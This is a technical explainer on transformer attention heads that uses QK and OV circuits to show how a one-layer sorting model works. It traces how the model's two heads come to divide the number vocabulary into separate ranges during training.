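# How attention heads divide the vocabulary in small transformers, and the role of OV circuits

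## What an attention head does: the QK and OV circuits

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts, at each position, which symbol comes next. Its attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a layer usually contains several heads running in parallel. The network's designer does not assign functions to the heads, so any specialization arises during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct a trained network's algorithm from its weights, have to find it afterwards.

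Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. A single head can do this alone, so two heads could behave in several ways. Both might copy every number, each might handle part of the number range, or one might partly undo what the other does. We can mostly tell which of these happens from two matrices for each head, the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

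### From tokens to logits

A token is a symbol that the model reads or predicts, and the vocabulary is the set of all tokens. The sorting model's vocabulary has 52 tokens, the numbers 0 to 50 and a separator (SEP). Each training sequence consists of an unsorted list, the separator, and then the sorted list, for example 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8. The model has to predict each sorted number from all the tokens before it.

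The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one row of 96 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For each token in the input, that row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total to which each later component adds its output. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the 96 numbers into 52 logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to all 52 logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely.

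The attention layer sits in between. Each head has four matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map the 96 numbers at each position to a query, a key and a value of 48 numbers each (the head dimension). The head computes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position so far, divides by $\sqrt{48}$, and applies softmax across positions to get the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to 96 numbers, which are added to the residual stream.

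Full-sized transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron layers. The sorting model has no perceptron layers, which makes its weights much easier to read.

### The two circuits

The decomposition that makes them readable comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They noticed that where a head attends and what it does with the token it attends to are separable questions. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where, $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what, and the matrices in each pair only ever act as a product. Multiply each product by the embedding and unembedding matrices and the result is a table with tokens on both sides:

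$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

For the sorting model, both tables are 52 by 52. The notation here follows Urdshals and Urdshals, who treat vectors as rows, so the computation runs from left to right. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so the same matrices appear in the opposite order in their formulas. Nanda acknowledges in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the wider field uses "circuit" loosely. Here it always means one of these two tables.

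Researchers usually plot the QK and OV circuits as heat maps. In the QK map, the row is the token at the current position and the column is a token the head could attend to. A bright entry in row 10, column 12 means that when the current token is 10, the head attends strongly to a 12 if the context contains one. The diagonal shows how strongly a token attends to copies of itself.

Each row of the OV map corresponds to a token the head attends to, and each column to a token the model could predict. Row 12 therefore shows how attending to a 12 changes each of the 52 logits. The diagonal entry in that row is the effect on the logit of 12. If it is positive, attending to a 12 makes the model more likely to output 12, and a head with a positive diagonal is called a copying head. A negative entry means that attending to the token makes the model less likely to output it, which also occurs in trained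 models. The off-diagonal entries are effects on the logits of other tokens, such as an increase for 13 when the head attends to 12.

A positive diagonal entry is informative only relative to the rest of its row, because adding a constant to a whole row of the OV circuit raises all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in 151 one-layer, one-head transformers that they trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The average off-diagonal entry was about 21.7 below the diagonal entry in its row. When the head attends only to one token, a difference of that size multiplies the odds of outputting that token rather than another by more than a billion.

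In the model that finds the maximum, the QK and OV tables combine into an algorithm. The QK score barely depends on the row and rises steadily with the column. Each step up in the attended number adds about 1.24 to the scaled score, so a 41 gets about 3.4 times the attention of a 40. The head therefore attends most to the largest number, and the OV circuit copies that number to the output. The sorting model has similar circuits, but its QK circuit favours the next number up instead of the largest.

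Copying is common outside such toy tasks too. Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model were significantly copying. They summarised each OV circuit by its eigenvalues, whose sum equals the sum of the diagonal, but warned that this summary is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit. Finding out which tokens each head handles requires looking at the individual diagonal entries, not a single summary number. A head that copies half the vocabulary strongly and ignores the rest can have the same diagonal sum as a head that copies all of it at half that strength.

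### Why heads can share, divide or cancel work

The residual stream is a sum, and unembedding is a matrix multiplication, which treats each part of a sum separately. So the logits come apart as well. Write $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens so far, $a^h_j$ for the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$, and a token in parentheses for that token's row of a matrix. Leaving normalisation and position aside for the moment,

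$$\text{logits} = (W_E W_U)(t_n) + \sum_{h} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a^h_j \, W^h_{OV}(t_j)$$

The first term is the direct path, the effect of the current token on the prediction without any attention. The rest is attention weight times OV row, summed over attended tokens and heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that this sum is mathematically identical to the standard description of attention, which obscures it by concatenating the heads' outputs before one large multiplication. Researchers have also used the sum to study much larger models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a version of it to work out which heads carry a given piece of information in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production language model.

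Within one layer, no head receives another head's output. Each head adds its output to a shared total, and the training loss depends only on that total. If two heads attend to the same places, shifting copying strength from one to the other, entry by entry, would not change the model's predictions. As a result, a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already handles that token, as Elhage and colleagues mention in passing. A single head's weights can therefore be misleading when examined alone.

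A head's OV row for an attended token is the same whatever the current token is, so a single head cannot adapt what it copies to the current token. Elhage and colleagues found errors in language models that result from this. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV table determines what attending to "keep" makes more likely, while a separate QK table determines when it attends to "keep". A second head with its own pair of tables can relax this constraint, though whether that helps depends on the task.

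### What the two matrices leave out

A QK entry is a score, and the resulting attention weight also depends on the other tokens in the context. If one token scores 3 and another scores 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token that also scores 3 lowers the first token's share to 47%, though its QK entry hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues list this competition as a limitation of their method, since explaining why a head attends to one place can require explaining why it doesn't attend to the others. The weights also have to sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. To have little effect on the output for some input, it has to attend to a token whose OV row is nearly flat.

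A token-by-token table also leaves out position, which transformers usually make available to heads. The omission hardly mattered in the models of Gross and colleagues, where deleting the position-dependent part of the QK circuit changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. It would matter a good deal in the language models of Elhage and colleagues, where a few heads attend mainly by relative position, for instance to the previous token.

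Layer normalisation, which the baseline sorting model uses, rescales a position's vector to a standard size before the next component uses it. Elhage and colleagues showed that most of this operation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The exception is the division by the vector's spread, which differs from one input to the next. In a one-layer model, the last normalisation comes after the heads have added their outputs, so it multiplies the direct path and both heads' terms by the same factor. This preserves their relative sizes but changes the model's confidence. Because the factor depends on the whole sum, a large output from one head also affects how much the other head's output counts.

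### A four-token example

In this example, the vocabulary is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we ignore normalisation, position and the direct path. The context contains a 2 and a 4, and the right answer is 2. Both heads put 0.75 of their attention on the 2 and 0.25 on the 4. All off-diagonal OV entries are zero. Each list below gives values for tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order.

| Arrangement | OV diagonal, head 1 | OV diagonal, head 2 | Logits from head 1 | Logits from head 2 | Sum |
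|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy everything | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 0, 6, 0, 2 |
| Each copies two tokens | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 6, 0, 2 |
| One copies, one has a negative diagonal | 10, 10, 10, 10 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0, 7.5, 0, 2.5 | 0, −1.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, 6, 0, 2 |

The sums are identical, and the probability of the right answer is 97.7% in each arrangement. As long as the two heads have the same attention pattern, testing the model's outputs can't distinguish the arrangements.

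Ablation, which removes a head's contribution to see how the model's output changes, can distinguish two heads that both copy every token from two heads that copy two tokens each. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Urdshals and Urdshals instead replaced it with the head's average output over the dataset, which removes only the part that varies with the input. With zero ablation, when both heads copy every token, removing either one lowers the probability of the correct answer to 81%. When each head copies two tokens, removing head 1 makes the model answer 4 instead of 2, and the probability of 2 falls below 10%.

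On this input, removing head 2 raises the probability of 2 to 99.3% in the divided arrangement and to 99.2% in the arrangement with the negative diagonal, so the test doesn't distinguish a head that specialises in other tokens from one that suppresses. If the attention weights are swapped so that 4 is the right answer, then without head 2 the probability of 4 drops below 10% in the divided model but is still 99.2% in the other. An ablation has to cover inputs from the whole vocabulary before it can show much about which head handles which tokens.

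The example also shows that a negative diagonal does not always make the model less confident. Head 1 alone, with its diagonal of 10, gives the right answer a probability of 99.2%. If head 2 attends as head 1 does, it lowers this to 97.7%. But if head 2 puts all its attention on the 4, it subtracts 2 from the runner-up's logit and nothing from the winner's, which raises the probability of the right answer to 99.8%. Head 2's OV circuit is the same in both cases, so its QK circuit determines whether it raises or lowers the model's confidence.

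### Rank, and the pull of weight decay

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has; all other rows are weighted sums of those. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than the smallest dimension of any matrix in it. A head computes its output from value vectors of 48 numbers and its attention scores from queries and keys of 48 numbers, so neither circuit can have a rank above 48, although both tables are 52 by 52. In the untrained sorting model, every circuit has rank 48.

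The limited rank of an OV circuit does not seem to force heads to divide the vocabulary. A perfect copier, with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, would need rank 52, but a head only needs the diagonal to stand out, and rank 2 is enough for that in principle. If the tokens are spaced evenly around a circle and each OV entry is the dot product of two points, every token's largest entry is its own. Neighbouring entries would be almost as large, though, so with 52 tokens the diagonal entries would have to be nearly 700 to put each token 5 ahead of its neighbours. A head dimension of 48 allows the same margin with much smaller entries. Gross and colleagues' models copy from a vocabulary of 64 through a head dimension of 32, and the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for every number above about 7. Their QK circuits need even less rank, since one component has a singular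 value (roughly, its strength) of about 7,800 and the next has 13.

Training can push the rank well below the limit. The baseline sorting model is trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. A head's matrices work in multiplied pairs. Weight decay's penalty on the squared entries of both matrices in a pair amounts to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, which drives the weak components to zero. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, confirmed that weight decay substantially reduces the rank of both the QK and OV products in trained models. The size of the reduction depends on the setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the default amount of weight decay left the attention matrices close to full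 rank, and stronger decay lowered their rank.

In the four-token example, suppose the embedding and unembedding are fixed and trivial, so that weight decay acts directly on the singular values of the OV tables. These sum to 32 when both heads copy everything, when each copies two tokens, and when one head has a diagonal of 8 and the other is inactive. The sum is the same when each head copies two tokens even though the combined rank is 4, compared with 8 when both copy everything. Only the arrangement with the negative diagonal has a larger sum, 48, because one head partly cancels what the other adds. The OV penalty is therefore the same whether the heads share the tokens, divide them or leave them all to one head. The QK penalty favours using one head, which needs only one attention pattern, while two active heads need two. By this reckoning, a second head remains active only if a different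 attention pattern, or a different set of tokens to copy, improves the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

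## How a one-layer transformer sorts a list

### The task and the baseline model

Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, published a small sorting transformer in October 2023 and challenged readers to reverse-engineer it. Urdshals and Urdshals trained their models on the same task. The ten numbers in a list are all different, drawn uniformly from 0 to 50 and left in random order, so a training sequence has 21 tokens with the separator and the sorted copy. An earlier blog post on their experiments, *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, includes an example with this list:

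14, 47, 15, 6, 27, 41, 8, 16, 4, 48

The sorted list is 4, 6, 8, 14, 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48. The loss counts ten predictions per sequence, one at the separator and one at each of the first nine sorted numbers. It excludes positions before the separator, where the order is random and there is nothing useful to learn, and the last number, which nothing follows. Each prediction contributes its cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. This is 0 when the probability is 1 and 0.69 when it is one half. During training the input always contains the correct sorted list, so a mistake at one position does not carry over to the next.

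The baseline model has two heads of dimension 48, a residual stream of width 96 and layer normalisation. Urdshals and Urdshals trained it on 150,000 lists in batches of 512, so one pass through the data takes about 293 steps. They used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.005.

Memorising lists would not help the model much, because there are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten numbers out of 51, and the training set covers at most one in 85,000 of them. Urdshals and Urdshals also checked that no sequence appeared in both the training and the validation data, and saw no difference between the two losses.

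### Attend to the next number, then copy it

Because no number repeats, the correct prediction is always the smallest number in the context that is larger than the current one. The numbers already sorted are never larger than the current one, so the model doesn't need to track which ones it has used. McDougall found that in the trained model, the QK circuit directs attention to the smallest number larger than the current one, and the OV circuit copies that number to the output.

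When the current token in the list above is 16, the attention scores come from row 16 of the QK circuit. They are low up to column 16, highest just to the right of the diagonal, and then fall. Of the four larger numbers in the list (47, 27, 41 and 48), 27 is closest to 16 and gets most of the attention. Row 27 of the OV circuit peaks at column 27, so the logit of 27 rises most. The current token is then 27, and the same step produces 41. When the current token is 47, 48 is the only larger number left.

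Sorting starts at the separator. It has no numerical value, but McDougall found that it attends to the smallest number in the list, here 4. Its QK row therefore has to decrease across the whole range from 0 to 50, as the row for a number below 0 would.

This QK circuit has to be more complicated than the one in the maximum-finding model of Gross and colleagues, where every row ranked the columns in the same order. A table with one component can rank the columns only in one order or its reverse, and sorting needs many different orders. For example, the separator's row ranks 0 first and 50 last, while row 25 ranks 26 first, 50 well below 26, and 0 through 25 below 50.

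"Attends to the smallest larger number" is also an idealisation, since softmax spreads attention over several numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals use the example of a sorted list that contains 10, 12, 15. When the current number is 10 and the OV diagonal is equally strong for 12 and 15, the model can favour 12 only through the difference in attention. Suppose the scaled score falls by 0.5 each time the attended number increases by 1 (an invented figure). Then 12 gets about 4.5 times as much attention as 15. If the list contained 12 and 13 instead, the ratio would be only about 1.6. A steeper fall would separate neighbours better, but it requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

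When lists drawn this way are sorted, about one in five gaps between neighbouring numbers is exactly 1, and only about one in 200 is 20 or more. McDougall reported that large gaps can make the model fail because so few of them appear in training. Urdshals and Urdshals found a similar weakness in the baseline model. The mean loss was between 0.30 and 0.62 in the parts of the QK circuit that matter only for large gaps, compared with less than 0.04 in the parts next to the diagonal. The model has therefore learned the rule better for the gaps that are common in training.

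### One head is enough

This algorithm does not need a second head. Bagiński and Kolly reached that conclusion in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (January 2023), months before McDougall's challenge. They trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer on lists without repeats. It learned to search the unsorted list for numbers larger than the current one, with more weight on the closer ones. They found this pattern clearest in models with one head and reported that adding heads led to more complex algorithms. Their work was a hackathon entry and would be weak evidence alone, but the results of two later sets of experiments agree with it.

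They also tried models with no attention layer. These have just the direct path, so their predictions can depend only on the current token. For the task described here, their best prediction after any number is that number plus one, which is right about one time in five, so higher accuracy requires attention.

Qi and Zhong analysed several one-head sorters during a bootcamp in January 2023. Their models had no normalisation, a hidden dimension of 56 and about 15,000 parameters. One of them sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 14. After training on about 5,000 batches of 1,024 lists, it sorted every possible set of numbers correctly. Its QK circuit was upper-triangular, meaning that the head attended to numbers larger than the current one. Among these, it tended to attend more to the smaller ones. The largest entries of the OV circuit lay on the diagonal. A number's position in the unsorted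 list made very little difference.

There are only 3,003 such sets, and the model was probably trained on all of them, so its perfect score is weak evidence about the algorithm. The two tables provide better evidence, and they also show where the model departs from the rule. The largest possible gap in these lists is 6, and only nine of the 3,003 sets contain it. For a gap of 6, the QK circuit gives the current number a higher attention score than the correct next one. The input with the highest loss was a shuffled version of 0, 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14, which has this gap between its two smallest numbers. Qi and Zhong think the model still sorts these lists because it was trained on all nine. The weakness resembles the one McDougall found with large jumps, in a much smaller model.

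In the most direct test, Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline model without one of its heads. They kept the remaining head at dimension 48, which halved the number of weights in the attention layer. According to *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, the one-head model reached 100% accuracy around training step 100. If the batches held 512 lists there too, it had processed about 51,000 lists by then, roughly a third of one pass through the data. The QK circuit had high values above the diagonal and low values below it, and the OV circuit had a clear positive diagonal, as in McDougall's two-head model. Around step 1,000, stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in the OV circuit and the model's measured complexity fell slightly, but its accuracy did not change.

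### A different algorithm with a similar OV circuit

A model with a positive OV diagonal may sort differently. Qi and Zhong found a second algorithm in another of their one-head models, whose OV rows also peak on the diagonal. This model received between one and ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed, and had to output the whole sorted list at once. Every position had access to the full unsorted list but not to the sorted numbers before it, so the model could not find the next number above the previous output.

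It appears to compute a score for every candidate number $x$ instead. Write $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ for the list, and count places in the sorted list from $k = 0$. The score is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) x$$

and the number with the highest score belongs in place $k$. To see why, increase $x$ by one. The last term adds $k + \tfrac{1}{2}$, and every list number that is no larger than the old $x$ subtracts 1. The score keeps rising as long as at most $k$ list numbers have been passed, and it starts to fall once $k + 1$ have. It therefore peaks at the number in place $k$. For the list 3, 10 and $k = 1$, the score is 4.5 at 3, 8 at 10 and 7.5 at 11, so the second number is 10.

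Attention can compute this sum because it adds up OV rows. At nearly every position, the model spread its attention almost evenly over the numbers from 0 to 8, whatever the current token was. Each number's OV row was roughly two straight lines that met in a peak at that number, and adding these rows gives the first term. The second term came from a start-of-sequence token. Attending to it raised the logits of larger numbers, and its share of the attention grew steadily with position.

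The model's errors also fit the scoring rule. The model passed its initial tests but failed on two of a further million lists. Given one 0 and seven 9s, it output 0, then 5, then 9s. Under the scoring rule, the score for second place rises by only half a point per step between 0 and 9, so small inaccuracies in the learned curves could give the highest score to a number in between. A head that copies the next number from the list should not output a 5 that isn't there.

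Both models have OV circuits that peak on the diagonal, but their QK circuits differ. The baseline sorting model's QK circuit is upper-triangular, and the band above its diagonal is the reason to think the model compares each candidate with the current number. The other model's QK circuit hardly depends on the current number.

The data seems to partly determine which algorithm a model learns. In a third experiment, Qi and Zhong allowed numbers to repeat but gave the model access to its earlier outputs, as in the baseline task. Looking for a number larger than the current one always works in the baseline task, where numbers never repeat, but here it fails whenever the next number equals the current one. The model sorted 98.6% of random lists and seemed to mix the two algorithms, though Qi and Zhong were not certain of this. When they made the query the same for every current token, so that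 the head could not use the earlier outputs, accuracy rose to 100%. Their explanation is that comparing with the previous number is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. The band above the diagonal did appear early in training, before the attention began to even out.

### When numbers are close together

Suppose $x < y < z$ are neighbours in the sorted list, close in value, and $x$ is the current number. The model should predict $y$ next. McDougall found that in such cases $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, yet the model still predicts $y$. Vlad K, whose solution McDougall judged the best, had noticed this attention pattern and worked out why it doesn't stop the model from predicting correctly.

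The OV entries next to the diagonal explain this. Attending to a number raises that number's logit a lot. It also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

Some invented figures show how this can reverse the outcome. Let $x$ put 0.45 of its attention on $y$ and 0.55 on $z$. Attending to a number adds 10 to its own logit and 4 to that of its lower neighbour, and subtracts 3 from that of its upper neighbour, each multiplied by the attention weight. Then

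$$\text{logit of } y = 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 4 = 6.7$$

$$\text{logit of } z = 0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 3 = 4.15$$

and $y$ wins by 2.55. With the diagonal entries alone, $y$ would get 4.5 and $z$ 5.5, and the model would skip a number. Without the correction, $y$ needs more than half of the attention to win. With it, anything above 6/19, or about 32%, is enough.

A lopsided correction makes sense if the head attends only to numbers above $x$. Any number it attends to is then a candidate for the next place, so the right answer is either that number or a smaller one. Lowering the logits just above the attended number therefore does no harm, and raising those just below it helps when the head attends to the number after the right one. Imprecise copying would probably raise the neighbours on both sides.

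Raising the lower neighbour reduces the lead of $z$ when $y$ is not in the list. If all the attention goes to $z$, then $z$ gets 10 and the absent number below it gets 4, so the lead is 6 instead of 10. With that lead, $z$ is still about 400 times as likely as its neighbour.

A correction that depends only on the distance between two numbers would appear on the heat map as stripes beside the diagonal. The stripes in the one-head model may be this correction, although Urdshals and Urdshals link them only to the fact that sorting works the same way everywhere on the number line. Such a correction would be a pattern within a single OV table, so it would not require a second head.

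Larger sorting models behave similarly. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes models in which only one attention layer matters for sorting. That layer attends mostly to the next number and partly to larger ones, and the model predicts correctly even when the layer attends most to the wrong number. The paper's hypothesis is that attention selects a set of candidates, and that two multilayer perceptron layers and the unembedding then choose among them. The baseline model has no perceptron layers, so only the OV entries and the direct path can determine which candidate it predicts.

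One head can therefore sort these lists with full accuracy, but some loss remains. In the example with close numbers, counting only $y$ and $z$, the right answer has a probability of about 93%, which gives a loss of 0.075. Training continues to reduce such losses after the model gets every list right. A second head is another way to reduce them, though weight decay penalizes the extra weights. In McDougall's model both heads were active, and they handled mostly separate ranges of numbers. Since one head is enough to sort, the second head's contribution still needs explaining.

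## Vocabulary splitting: each head takes separate ranges of numbers

In McDougall's sorting model, one head handles the numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest. McDougall reported this in *Mech Interp Challenge* in November 2023, along with the solution to the sorting challenge, and described the head with the narrower range as less important. Urdshals and Urdshals later found the same kind of division in their baseline model, tracked how it forms during training, and named it vocabulary splitting.

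### What counts as splitting

In a model with vocabulary splitting, each number has a substantial positive OV diagonal entry in only one head, and the numbers that a head copies form one or more unbroken ranges. In McDougall's model, the head that handles most numbers has two ranges, approximately 0 to 27 and 38 to 50, and the other head's range lies between them. If one head copied the even numbers and another copied the odd numbers, they would divide the vocabulary, but not in this sense, because neither would have an unbroken range.

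A head's range covers the numbers it copies as possible answers, not the current number. Both heads contribute to every prediction, but each can promote only the answers in its own range.

When two heads copy overlapping ranges, many numbers have a positive diagonal entry in both heads. In one-head sorting, one head's circuits are orders of magnitude weaker than the other's, so the stronger head does nearly all the copying for every number. In a split model, each head does most of the copying for some numbers and little for the others. The heads' shares can be unequal, and the narrow range in McDougall's model contains only about ten of the 51 numbers.

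Trained heads do not separate perfectly. If both heads have a positive entry for a number, Urdshals and Urdshals assign it to the head with the larger entry, so the ranges can look separate even where the heads overlap. They also classified their models by eye from heat maps, which leaves room for judgement. For example, they list a model with a vocabulary of 202 tokens as split, although one of its heads ended training with a positive diagonal over the whole vocabulary. They note that this seems to be a qualitatively different solution.

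### How the heads come to divide the numbers

Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the baseline run by measuring loss on two sets of lists. The first set contained new lists drawn in the same way as the training data, where neighbouring numbers in the sorted list differ by 4.7 on average. The second contained closely spaced lists, with an average gap of 2.2, that the model never saw in training.

*Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* calls roughly the first hundred training steps initial learning. The loss falls steeply on both kinds of list, and a diagonal begins to form in both OV circuits. By the end of this period the model can sort. The 100% accuracy reported at this point is for the one-head model, but the paper describes the two-head model's circuits as developing in much the same way.

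In the next stage, the loss is nearly constant. Both heads now have a clear OV diagonal, and both QK circuits have the band of high values above the diagonal that directs attention to larger numbers. The 2024 post describes each head as covering the entire vocabulary at this point, while the later paper says the OV diagonals overlap partially. If the overlap is partial, the heads already differ somewhat before they divide the numbers.

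The heads begin to divide the vocabulary around step 1,000, after between three and four passes through the data. The OV diagonals separate into contiguous ranges that alternate between the heads at nearly regular intervals. The QK circuits change only slightly at first. Late in training, long after the complexity measure has levelled off, their high values sharpen into triangular regions above the diagonal that match the ranges in the OV circuits. So the heads first learn to copy different numbers, and their attention patterns adjust later. The arrangement then stays stable until the end of training.

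The model already sorted correctly some 900 steps before the heads divided the numbers, so sorting accuracy cannot explain the division. When the heads divide, the loss falls only on lists like those in the training data, not on the closely spaced lists. The change therefore seems to help with the gaps typical in training rather than with sorting in general.

The boundaries between these stages are partly a matter of choice. Urdshals and Urdshals placed them where several signs changed together, including patterns in the heat maps that they judged by eye. They also considered placing boundaries only where a measure reaches a minimum or a maximum. That rule would remove the separate stage of overlapping heads but keep the splitting stage. The finding that the heads divide the vocabulary after the model has learned to sort is therefore firmer than the number of stages.

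### A measure of overlap

To follow the division numerically, *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* defines the overlap of two heads. Let $W^1$ and $W^2$ be the OV circuits of the two heads, or their QK circuits. Then

$$O = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} \left|W^1_{ij} - W^2_{ij}\right|}{\sum_{ij} \left(\left|W^1_{ij}\right| + \left|W^2_{ij}\right|\right)}$$

The numerator is the total difference between the tables, and the denominator is their total size. Identical tables have an overlap of 1. If no entry is nonzero in both tables, the overlap is 0. In the post, a two-head model's overlap is the average of the overlap between its OV circuits and the overlap between its QK circuits.

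As an example, take a vocabulary of four tokens and two OV circuits with zeros off the diagonal. Suppose the diagonals are 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 5, 6. The differences are 4, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 12, and the sizes add up to 32. The overlap is

$$1 - \frac{12}{32} = 0.625$$

If training then moves the copying strength until the diagonals are 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 8, 8, the differences also add up to 32 and the overlap is 0. The combined copying strength for each token is 8 before and after this change.

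In the baseline run, the overlap is highest when the model's measured complexity peaks, just before the heads divide the vocabulary, and then both measures fall. Untrained heads would already have some overlap, since the formula gives about 0.29 for two unrelated tables whose entries are normally distributed with the same spread. The heads therefore seem to become more alike while both learn to copy numbers and attend to larger ones, and less alike afterwards.

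Low overlap alone doesn't prove that a model is split. The OV overlap is also 0 when one head has a diagonal of 10 for every token and the other has −2, or when one head copies everything and the other has only zeros. In practice, a run without layer normalisation ended with less overlap than the baseline model, although one head handled most of the vocabulary. Adding a constant to a whole row of a QK circuit also changes the overlap, even though the attention weights, and so the model's behaviour, stay the same. The heat maps are needed to tell how the heads differ.

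### The nine active regions

Once the heads have divided the numbers, the effect of a QK entry depends on whether the head copies the number it attends to. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore outlined the "active regions" of each QK circuit, which lie above the diagonal in the columns for numbers the head copies. They subdivided these by the ranges containing the current and attended numbers, which gave nine regions for the baseline model.

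They show the ranges on a heat map, but the ranges can also be calculated from how often each region contains the correct next number. The training lists are uniform random draws, so these frequencies follow from counting. The calculation gives head 1 the numbers 0–4, 19–31 and 46–50, and head 2 the numbers 5–18 and 32–45. Moving any boundary by one number would change a frequency by more than a percentage point, so the boundaries are unlikely to be wrong. Head 1 copies 23 numbers in three ranges and head 2 copies 28 in two. The three inner ranges contain 14, 13 and 14 numbers, which fits the description of the pattern as almost periodic.

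Urdshals and Urdshals report the frequencies and losses below for the end of training, and the number ranges come from the calculation. The frequencies exclude the first number of each sorted list, which the model predicts at the separator.

| Region | Head | Current number | Next number | Share of predictions | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 3.3% | 0.039 |
| 2 | 1 | 0–4 | 19–31 | 0.25% | 0.58 |
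| 3 | 1 | 5–31 | 19–31 | 28.0% | 0.037 |
| 4 | 1 | 0–4 | 46–50 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 5–31 | 46–50 | 0.24% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1 | 32–50 | 46–50 | 10.7% | 0.022 |
| 7 | 2 | 0–18 | 5–18 | 27.0% | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2 | 0–18 | 32–45 | 0.41% | 0.62 |
| 9 | 2 | 19–45 | 32–45 | 30.1% | 0.033 |

Region 4 is empty because only one possible list of ten different numbers has a number up to 4 followed directly by one from 46 upwards: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50. The two can be neighbours only if the list contains nothing in between.

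### Following a list through both heads

The list from the previous section sorts to 4, 6, 8, 14, 15, 16, 27, 41, 47, 48. When the current number is 14, the next number, 15, is also in head 2's range from 5 to 18. The prediction depends on region 7, where the attention scores fall from left to right. Head 2 therefore attends more to 15 than to 16, which favours 15 as the prediction.

Two steps later, the current number is 16 and the next is 27, which belongs to head 1. Row 16 of head 1's QK circuit has a high score for 27 (region 3), and its OV circuit copies 27 to the output. It makes no difference that 16 is in head 2's range. In four of this list's nine predictions, the current number and the answer belong to different heads. The average for random lists is about 35%.

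Head 2 also produces an output when the current number is 16. The smallest number above 16 that it copies is 41, so if it attended mainly to 41, it would promote the wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose each head has a diagonal entry of 12 for the numbers it copies and 0 for the rest, with zeros off the diagonal. Head 1 puts 0.8 of its attention on 27, which adds 9.6 to the logit of 27. Head 2 puts 0.3 of its attention on 41, which adds 3.6 to the logit of 41, and the rest on numbers it does not copy. Then 27 leads 41 by 6 and is about 400 times as likely. But if head 2 put all its attention on 41, the logit of 41 would be 12 and the model would predict 41 instead of 27.

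Dividing the OV diagonals is therefore not enough to sort correctly. The QK circuits also have to prevent the head that doesn't copy the answer from attending too strongly to its own numbers. One way would be for head 2 to attend to 27, which it barely copies. When 27 is not in the list, this attention would move to the remaining numbers, including 41, which may then be the right answer. The nine regions can't show whether the model does this, because they leave out entries for numbers a head does not copy, even though those entries affect the attention weights.

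### Where the split model is unsure

The five regions that touch the diagonal contain about 99% of the correct next numbers. Their mean losses correspond to a typical probability of 96% to 98% for the right answer. Regions 2, 5 and 8 lie far from the diagonal, and the typical probability there is only about 54% to 74%. These three regions account for less than 1% of the predictions but about an eighth of the total loss in the table.

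The attention scores are also less orderly in these rare regions. In all five regions next to the diagonal, the scores fall from left to right, as they must if the head is to favour the smallest of the larger numbers. Among the rare regions, they also fall in region 2, but they are almost flat in region 8 and rise on average in regions 4 and 5. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this to a lack of incentive to sort well where so few training examples depend on it.

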